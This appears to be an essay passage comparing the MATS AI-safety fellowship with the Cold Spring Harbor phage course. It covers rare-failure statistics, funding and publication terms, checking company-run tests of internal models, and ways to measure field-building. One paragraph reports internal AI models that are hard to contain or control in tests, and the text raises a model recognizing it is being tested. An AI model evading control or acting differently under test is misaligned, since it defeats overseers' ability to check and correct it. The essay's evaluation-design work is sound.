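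Rare failures are harder. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* independent runs is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is 3/*n*, this chance is about 5 percent. So if a fellow sees no misbehavior in *n* runs, the rate is probably below 3/*n*. At $20 a run, the plausible price used earlier for a long task, the largest MATS computing budget of $48,000 buys 2,400 runs. If all of them are clean, the rate is probably below 1 in 800. A company that ran the same model on a million such tasks could still see as many as 1,250 failures. Its staff can look for those failures in their own logs, but the fellow has no budget left for more runs.

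An outsider has no runs of an internal model and has to extrapolate from runs of public ones. Suppose three successive public models misbehave in 8, 4 and 2 percent of tests. Extrapolating gives about 1 percent for the next model, but that estimate is unreliable if the model can do things the earlier ones couldn't, such as recognize the test.

This gap currently appears wide. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, November 2026). Employees disagree about whether the problem is fixable, and some are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

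If that report is right, both sides of the dispute over jobs have a stronger case. Company employees are best placed to study the most worrying models, which is a reason for fellows to join them. But those employees depend on the company for their pay, and outsiders cannot check their conclusions. An outside researcher can still develop a test on open models and publish the code. A former fellow inside a company who knows the test from their time together in the fellowship may run it on the internal model, but might not be free to report the result.

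### An organizer's choices

The phage course cost too little for any patron to control it. Student fees covered most of its expenses, and its instructors had salaries elsewhere. MATS needs $5 million to $8 million for one full cohort's stipends and computing, not counting housing or staff. Anyone who provides a large part of that money has some influence, even if they never try to use it.

An organizer can limit this influence by paying all stipends from sources other than AI companies and accepting no more than, say, a fifth of the remaining budget from any one company. Free credits for a company's models should count toward that fifth, because computing can now cost more than the fellows do. A panel from several organizations could decide on extensions, treating the mentor's opinion as one piece of evidence. Independently funded extensions also give fellows up to a year when they can turn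 down a company job, or at least accept one for better reasons than needing to pay rent.

Publication by default means that a fellow may publish unless someone gives a specific reason against it. A company that provides access could have 30 days to read a draft and ask for the removal of trade secrets, security weaknesses or personal data, but it shouldn't be able to object to the conclusions. Any restriction should expire on a set date unless the company renews it. The board at Cold Spring Harbor had little to bargain with when it asked for an account of the anti-submarine work more than two years after it began, and it received a polite letter in reply.

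Some results shouldn't be published by default. MATS has nine biosecurity streams this winter, and a fellow who tests what a biological model can do might learn something that would help someone make a weapon. Scientists can disagree about which results to withhold, as Rosebury's book shows. Before each project in those streams starts, the organizer should appoint a reviewer who works for neither the mentor's employer nor the funder.

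Access is the hardest thing to obtain, since a company can refuse it. Cold Spring Harbor once got it on good terms. In 1945 the laboratory had a compact electron microscope on loan from the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Martha Baylor and Thorbjorn Sigurgeirsson, students in that summer's phage course, tested it with Reynolds. It magnified 3,500 times, so a phage 50 millionths of a millimeter wide made an image of about 0.17 millimeters, barely visible to the naked eye. At most 5 percent of their pictures were usable. The laboratory printed their unfavorable verdict in the same report in which Demerec thanked RCA for the loan.

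RCA risked little, because it also made a larger microscope that worked. An AI company would risk more with an internal model, and might fear leaks as well as bad publicity. It could still agree to run an outsider's test itself and return only the results. The outsider would then need some assurance that the company ran the test properly.

One way to check a company's result on an internal model is to have the company run the same test on a public model. Suppose the company reports misbehavior in 40 of 400 runs of the public model and 80 of 400 runs of the internal one. The fellow repeats the test on the public model and finds misbehavior in 44 of 400 runs. The two public results differ by 1 percentage point, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2 points. The company therefore probably set up the test correctly, and the internal model's 20 percent rate is worth taking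 seriously.

This procedure is better at catching mistakes than dishonesty, since a company could run the public half faithfully and alter the internal half. To guard against that, the organizer could ask for a trusted outsider to sit with the staff during the internal runs. If the company won't agree to any of this, the stream can still work on public models, and its fellows should say in their final talk that nobody outside the company has tested the internal ones.

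## Judging whether a program built a field

At least 30 of the roughly 130 people (23 percent) who took the first ten phage courses became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 78 percent of those who replied were working on alignment. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first counts only people who became recognized in their field, while the second counts any respondent working in it. To judge whether a program built a field, an organizer also has to ask what its participants would have done without it.

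### What became of the phage students

Hayes gives the figure of 30 in his memoir of Delbrück for the National Academy of Sciences, but doesn't name the 30 or define "recognized". The class lists for the first nine years add up to 125, so a tenth class of ordinary size would bring the total to about 140 and the share down to 21 percent. The missing definition matters more than this change in the share. Hayes concluded only that the course must at least have confirmed these people's interest in the subject.

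Some of the phage course's students would probably have entered the same field without it. Gordon Lark told the University of Utah Oral History Project that Szilard suggested he spend the summer either taking the phage course or going to Pacific Grove, California, for a course taught by the microbiologist Cornelis van Niel. Lark chose the phage course and had his first publication a year later. He might also have become a bacterial geneticist if he had gone to California, since people in Szilard's laboratory were already interested in him.

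The share of the field that had taken the course may be a more useful measure, because a course's students could all stay in a field of thousands and still make up very little of it. If most of Hayes's 30 were among the 100 or so phage researchers whom Delbrück counted in 1959, roughly a quarter of the field had taken the course. Similarly, at least four of the 14 people who revised chapters of Adams's textbook, or 29 percent, were former students.

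Both measures miss people who took the methods into other subjects. Marguerite Vogt, who was in the class of 1950, worked with Renato Dulbecco in the 1950s to adapt phage assays to animal viruses in cultured cells, according to *From plaques to pocks*. Hayes may not have counted her as a phage worker, although probably few students did more to spread the techniques. But the course doesn't deserve all the credit, because Dulbecco had worked on phages with Luria in 1948, before Vogt took the course. Macfarlane Burnet had made a similar transfer without any course, after an influenza outbreak in Australia in 1935. He grew the virus in fertilized eggs and counted the spots, or pocks, that it made on the membranes around the chick embryos.

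A more recent Cold Spring Harbor course has better records. Haynes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor*, looked up 143 former students on LinkedIn and institutional websites. Most had stayed in jobs related to synthetic biology or moved into new ones. Sixteen had advanced to faculty positions, and 43 had taken jobs in industrial biotechnology. This method doesn't rely on surveys, which successful alumni are more likely to answer, though successful people may also keep better profiles.

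This evidence doesn't show what effect the course had. The instructors usually pick applicants whose careers are already well underway, and Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that their students may have stayed in the field because they were already interested in it.

### Other explanations for the phage group's success

The phage course was one of several events at Cold Spring Harbor every summer. In June 1968, a month before that year's course, 354 scientists heard 92 papers at an eight-day symposium on how microorganisms copy their DNA, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1968* (1968). The laboratory also ran three other courses that summer and invited about 50 prominent researchers to give seminars.

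Watson wrote in the same report that many distinguished biologists had taken the summer courses before making their famous discoveries. He believed that they "often learned what was important to do" at Cold Spring Harbor. He knew these people well, but he was also the laboratory's director and was looking for donors. A biologist who came for a course one year and a symposium the next may not know which of the two taught them what was important.

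Delbrück's personal influence is another possible explanation. He was no longer the main instructor after 1947, and the course continued for 23 more years, so it didn't need him in the classroom. But he chose the phages, recruited many of the people and organized the meetings.

Delbrück also tried to build a research community around a different organism. In the early 1950s he became interested in how living things sense their surroundings and chose to study *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose stalks bend toward light. In 1968 he and three colleagues taught a three-week course on sensory processes at Cold Spring Harbor, with experiments on *Phycomyces*, bacteria, silk moths and mussels. The 15 students included physicists, a professor of materials science and a chemical engineer. George Streisinger, who had worked with Luria on phage crosses and was now a professor, also took the course. A research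 workshop on *Phycomyces* followed. The effort was much like the phage course, with the same founder and location, but *Phycomyces* never attracted a comparable following.

The field may have grown because of the phages themselves rather than the course. The molecular biologist William Summers, in a 2023 history of the phage group, presents phages as the right tool at the right time, according to Arun (2024) in a review of *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group*. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, recounts that plant viruses dominated the field in the 1930s, after Wendell Stanley crystallized tobacco mosaic virus. Biologists turned to phages because plant viruses were difficult to work with.

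But a good organism wasn't enough, since Burnet worked with phages in the 1930s and no community formed around him. Phages also weren't the only suitable virus. Creager argues in *The Life of a Virus* that tobacco mosaic virus became a model system for molecular biology too. The techniques and instruments that Stanley's laboratory developed for it spread to research on polio and influenza.

No community formed when researchers studied phages without Delbrück, or when Delbrück worked on something other than phages. Both efforts also had less money behind them, so these cases don't establish that the combination of Delbrück and phages was what mattered.

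Creager (2010) points out in *The paradox of the phage group* that charities paid for much of the virus research done in the mid-twentieth century, even before the federal government spent heavily on basic biomedical science. The most important were the American Cancer Society and the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the polio charity behind the March of Dimes. Emory Ellis studied phages at Caltech to find out whether viruses play a part in cancer. The polio charity later funded Delbrück's phage project there. When Watson lost a fellowship in 1952 because he moved from Copenhagen to Cambridge, the polio charity gave him another on Delbrück's strong recommendation.

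Burnet did his phage work before most of this money was available. In 1968, the year of the sensory course, Watson complained that federal money for science was harder to find than at any time in the previous decade. The two unsuccessful cases differed from the phage group in at least three ways, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

Some of the support came even earlier, in the 1930s, when the Rockefeller Foundation began paying physicists, chemists and mathematicians to work on biological problems. It also helped scientists who had fled the Nazis settle elsewhere. Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, notes that many founders of the field, including Delbrück, Luria and Stent, had emigrated from Europe. Delbrück had come to Caltech on a Rockefeller fellowship. The course couldn't have created this supply of talent, though it gave some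 of these people a quick way into phage research.

The course may still have had a real effect. A charity can pay for phage research only if somebody knows how to do it, and a course graduate needs a paid post to continue, so the course and the money probably each made the other more useful. The same is likely true of MATS, which has grown while AI companies and donors are hiring and funding many more safety researchers. Any capable person who entered the field in those years would have had some of the success that MATS alumni had.

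### The phage group's own history

Much of what people know about the phage group comes from its own members. *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, the 1966 volume of essays for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday, did much to establish the idea that molecular biology began with phages. Arun thinks it celebrates Delbrück more than it records the field's origins. She says the same of several later books, including one by Hayes. Hayes's figure of 30 may still be right, but he admired Delbrück, and he decided which students counted as recognized.

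The historian Pnina Abir-Am (2022), in a review of Neeraja Sankaran's *A Tale of Two Viruses*, is harsher. She calls the 1966 volume a "winner take all" collection that made American phage research appear to have started from scratch. Several researchers outside the United States had studied phages seriously before the war, including Burnet, Martin Schlesinger, and Eugène and Elisabeth Wollman. Schlesinger had investigated what phages are made of, and the Wollmans, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, had correctly concluded that phages have genetic continuity. The Nazis deported the Wollmans to Auschwitz, where they died, so they could not contribute to the 1966 volume.

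Abir-Am wonders why nobody confronted the leaders of the phage group about the predecessors they ignored. The omissions also affect any estimate of what the course achieved, because the plaque count and much of the thinking behind it were already in print by 1940. The course would deserve credit for almost everything its students knew only if phage research had started from nothing that year.

The British structural biologist John Kendrew (1967) reviewed the volume soon after it appeared. He had worked out the structure of the protein myoglobin, so he had a different history to defend. According to Olby, when Stent claimed that the field came mainly from the phage group, Kendrew replied that it had two origins. The Americans had studied how genes carry information, and the British had studied the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules. The discovery of DNA's structure fits this account,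 because Watson came from the first group and Francis Crick from the second.

The field may have had more than two roots. Olby adds the work on plant viruses and the biochemistry of cell division, which both camps tended to leave out. He also distrusts the search for roots, since people who work backward from today's molecular biology will notice only the research that led to it. The name is older than the course, since Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation was writing about a new "molecular biology" in 1938. *Bio-R/evolution in historiographic perspective* explains that historians still disagree about whether the field began in the 1930s or after the war. If it began in the 1930s, the course can't have founded it, because the course didn't open until 1945.

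Maloy, writing for Cold Spring Harbor's own press, says that the phage and bacterial genetics courses epitomize a scientific revolution of the kind Thomas Kuhn described. That seems too strong, since Olby looked for the sharp break that Kuhn's theory requires and found little sign of one. Most biologists before 1950 wrongly thought that genes were made of protein, but they were already looking for the same general kind of chemical explanation.

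A smaller claim has better evidence. The class lists, syllabus and reports of the phage meetings date from the time, so they don't depend on fond memories. They show that the course trained people every year, that some of them soon presented results, and that they used common methods. Kendrew had good reason to play down the phage group but still counted it as one of the field's two roots. Rheinberger, who isn't writing a tribute, lists Cold Spring Harbor and its annual course among the main centers of the postwar field, with Cambridge, Paris, Geneva and Brussels. He adds that standard organisms such as *Escherichia coli* gave even people working on other organisms something to compare their results with.

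The course therefore probably helped build the community of phage researchers. That community was one of several that produced molecular biology, and some of the field's most important discoveries came from collaborations between them.

### What the MATS surveys measure

Seventy-two alumni of MATS's first four programs answered the 2024 survey, 46 percent of the roughly 157 in all. Of the 72, 49 percent had a job or internship in alignment and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently.

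The 54 percent who didn't reply could change the picture a great deal. If a fraction *q* of them worked on alignment, the share for all alumni is:

share = 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × *q*

The share is about 36 percent if none of the nonrespondents worked on alignment and about 90 percent if all of them did. A reader has to guess where in this range the true share falls. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. If the nonrespondents were half as likely as the respondents to work on alignment, the share would be 57 percent.

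The bounds also depend on whether the definition includes independent researchers, who may have a grant and a full research program or may be looking for a job while working on a project at home. If only jobs and internships count, the bounds fall to about 22 and 76 percent.

Hayes counted something else altogether.

| | Phage course | MATS survey of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | People who became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists | People with a job, internship or independent project in alignment |
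| Out of whom | Everyone in the first ten classes | The 46 percent who replied |
| How long afterward | Up to several decades | From under a year to about two and a half years |
| Education | Over half had doctorates on arrival, up to 1949 | 20 percent of respondents had a doctorate |

The 78 percent and the 23 percent use different standards. The first includes even a MATS alum who started an internship the week before answering the survey, while the second includes only phage students who built reputations that Hayes still remembered many years later. The populations differ too. A professor such as Stuart Mudd could use the methods in his own work without becoming a phage specialist. Most MATS fellows come because they want to work on alignment, so those who leave the subject have usually failed to get what they came for. Nobody has a figure for MATS comparable to the 23 percent, and nobody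 can have one for many years.

Sixty-eight percent of the alumni surveyed had published alignment research during or after MATS, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. When the survey asked how MATS had affected their publications, 78 percent said they "possibly" or "probably" would not have published without it. This figure is separate from the 78 percent above, and it is weaker evidence because grateful alumni could easily answer "possibly." Ten percent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 8 percent said it had made the work much better.

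Thirty percent said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that eager would probably have looked for another way into the field if MATS had turned them down. MATS may still have helped them a great deal, but finding them in alignment a year later isn't much evidence that it did.

Some alumni mentioned drawbacks. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another said that leaving for a while to do unrelated research had slightly affected their relationship with their PhD supervisor. A third wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS and wasn't sure that this was an improvement. By contrast, one alum had interested more people at their university in alignment, and their adviser was about to offer a course on safety, though a survey of alumni wouldn't include the students who took it.

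MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses from cohorts through that summer. It warns that responding was voluntary and that the results lean heavily toward engaged and successful alumni. The results still show that the timing of a survey matters. Among respondents from cohorts before the eighth, 77 percent had published something since the program, compared with 36 percent in the two groups from the eighth cohort. The newer fellows may have had less time to publish.

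Respondents most often said that MATS had helped them by improving their research or technical skills (32 mentions). According to the commentary on these figures, people named skills less often than connections and credentials, which is true only if one adds categories together. A stronger résumé (30) and a mentor's reference (21) total 51 mentions, and professional connections (24) bring the total to 75, but some people may have named more than one of these. In the 2024 survey, alumni who described how MATS had helped them in hiring also named skills most often (49 percent), ahead of credentials that employers could recognize (38 percent).

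A fellow who learns to run better experiments adds something to the field wherever they work, but one who only gains a better résumé may just get a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have had. In that case the survey shows a success even though the field has gained nothing.

### Comparing people on either side of the admission line

The ideal way to find out what MATS changes would be to admit a random half of a group of suitable applicants and follow everyone. Mentors are unlikely to agree to that for a whole cohort, but the 2026 waiting list offers a natural substitute, since it included about 63 people who had come close to an offer.

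The last person to get an offer from a stream and the first person on its waiting list are probably very similar. MATS's scores explain so little of how fellows perform that a small difference in rank can't mean much. If people who narrowly got an offer do much better over the next five years than people who narrowly missed one, most of the difference should come from the offer. Since every stream ranks its own applicants, the comparison would have to be made within each stream and the results then combined.

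A single cohort is too small for this comparison. Suppose about half of the people in each group end up working on alignment. The gap between the 63 lowest-ranked people who received offers and the 63 on the waiting list would then have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The true gap would have to be about 25 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With five cohorts of the same size, a gap of 11 points would be enough. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it could collect that many applicants in less than two years.

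Some people on the waiting list will get in after all, when someone else declines or when they apply again. MATS found that returning applicants do better than first-time applicants, mostly because they get through the early stages more often. It would be wrong to move these people into the group of fellows, since they may be unusually determined. The usual remedy is to keep everyone in their original group and adjust for how many attended. Suppose 90 percent of those with offers attend MATS, and 30 percent of those on the waiting list eventually do. If 62 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second work on alignment five years later, then:

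effect of attending = (62 − 50) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 20 percentage points

This is the effect on people whose attendance depended on the offer. Others on the waiting list will go to Astra, SPAR or a PhD program, and the comparison should include them because a funder needs to know what MATS adds to the opportunities people already have.

Whether someone has a job in alignment is only a first measure. Three others come closer to the toolkit, standard of rigor and peer network that a program might give its participants:

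- **Shared methods.** Someone from another group takes each person's latest experimental paper and tries to reproduce the main measurement with public tools in a day or two.
- **Reuse of results.** The study counts papers by people outside the person's own team that use their code, data or trained models. An ordinary citation doesn't count, because people often cite work they haven't relied on.
- **Coauthorship.** The study counts coauthors at other institutions on projects that began after the program. Papers from the fellowship itself would give fellows an automatic advantage.

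Haynes and colleagues give an example of reuse. A 2015 session of their course covered biological sensors that work outside living cells, and one of the students later built on it to help develop a diagnostic platform called ROSALIND. A list of job titles wouldn't show that a method taught in the class was used in the product.

Whoever assesses the papers shouldn't know which group an author belongs to. The study should also look everyone up in public records as well as writing to them, because rejected applicants would probably be even less likely than alumni to answer a survey. If the study couldn't find 10 percent of each group and counted them all as failures, the gap it calculated could still be off by up to 10 percentage points.

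Even a well-run study comparing fellows with people on the waiting list would miss two effects on the rest of the field. Fellows may take jobs that people on the waiting list would otherwise have had, which makes the program look better than it is. Fellows may also publish tools that everyone uses, including people on the waiting list, which makes it look worse. The phage course probably had a large effect of this second kind, since its methods reached many people through manuals and colleagues. A study could look for this effect by comparing subjects instead of people, checking whether papers in a subject use shared methods more often after several related streams have trained fellows in those methods.

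The comparison also applies only to applicants near the admission cutoff. The strongest applicants might have done well without MATS, and some of the weakest might have gained little from it. Applicants near the cutoff are the right ones to study if a funder is deciding whether to pay for 20 more places, but their results don't show what would happen if MATS closed.

Five years is long enough to see who has stayed and whose work other people use, but too short to judge a field. Five years after the first phage course, Watson and Crick had not yet met. Even in 1968, when the course had been running for more than two decades, Stent predicted that molecular biology was about to decline. A few years later, biologists learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms, and the biotechnology industry grew out of that work.

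MATS could get a first answer before 2031. Its summary of the 2026 selection analysis mentions no follow-up of people on the waiting list, but the analysis uses application records going back to the sixth cohort, in the summer of 2024. If those records show who narrowly missed a place, someone could look up now what those applicants have done since. A historian might try the same for Cold Spring Harbor. The 1950 bacterial genetics course admitted 12 students from a large number of applicants, and if the laboratory kept the other applicants' letters, the historian could use the names to find their later papers.
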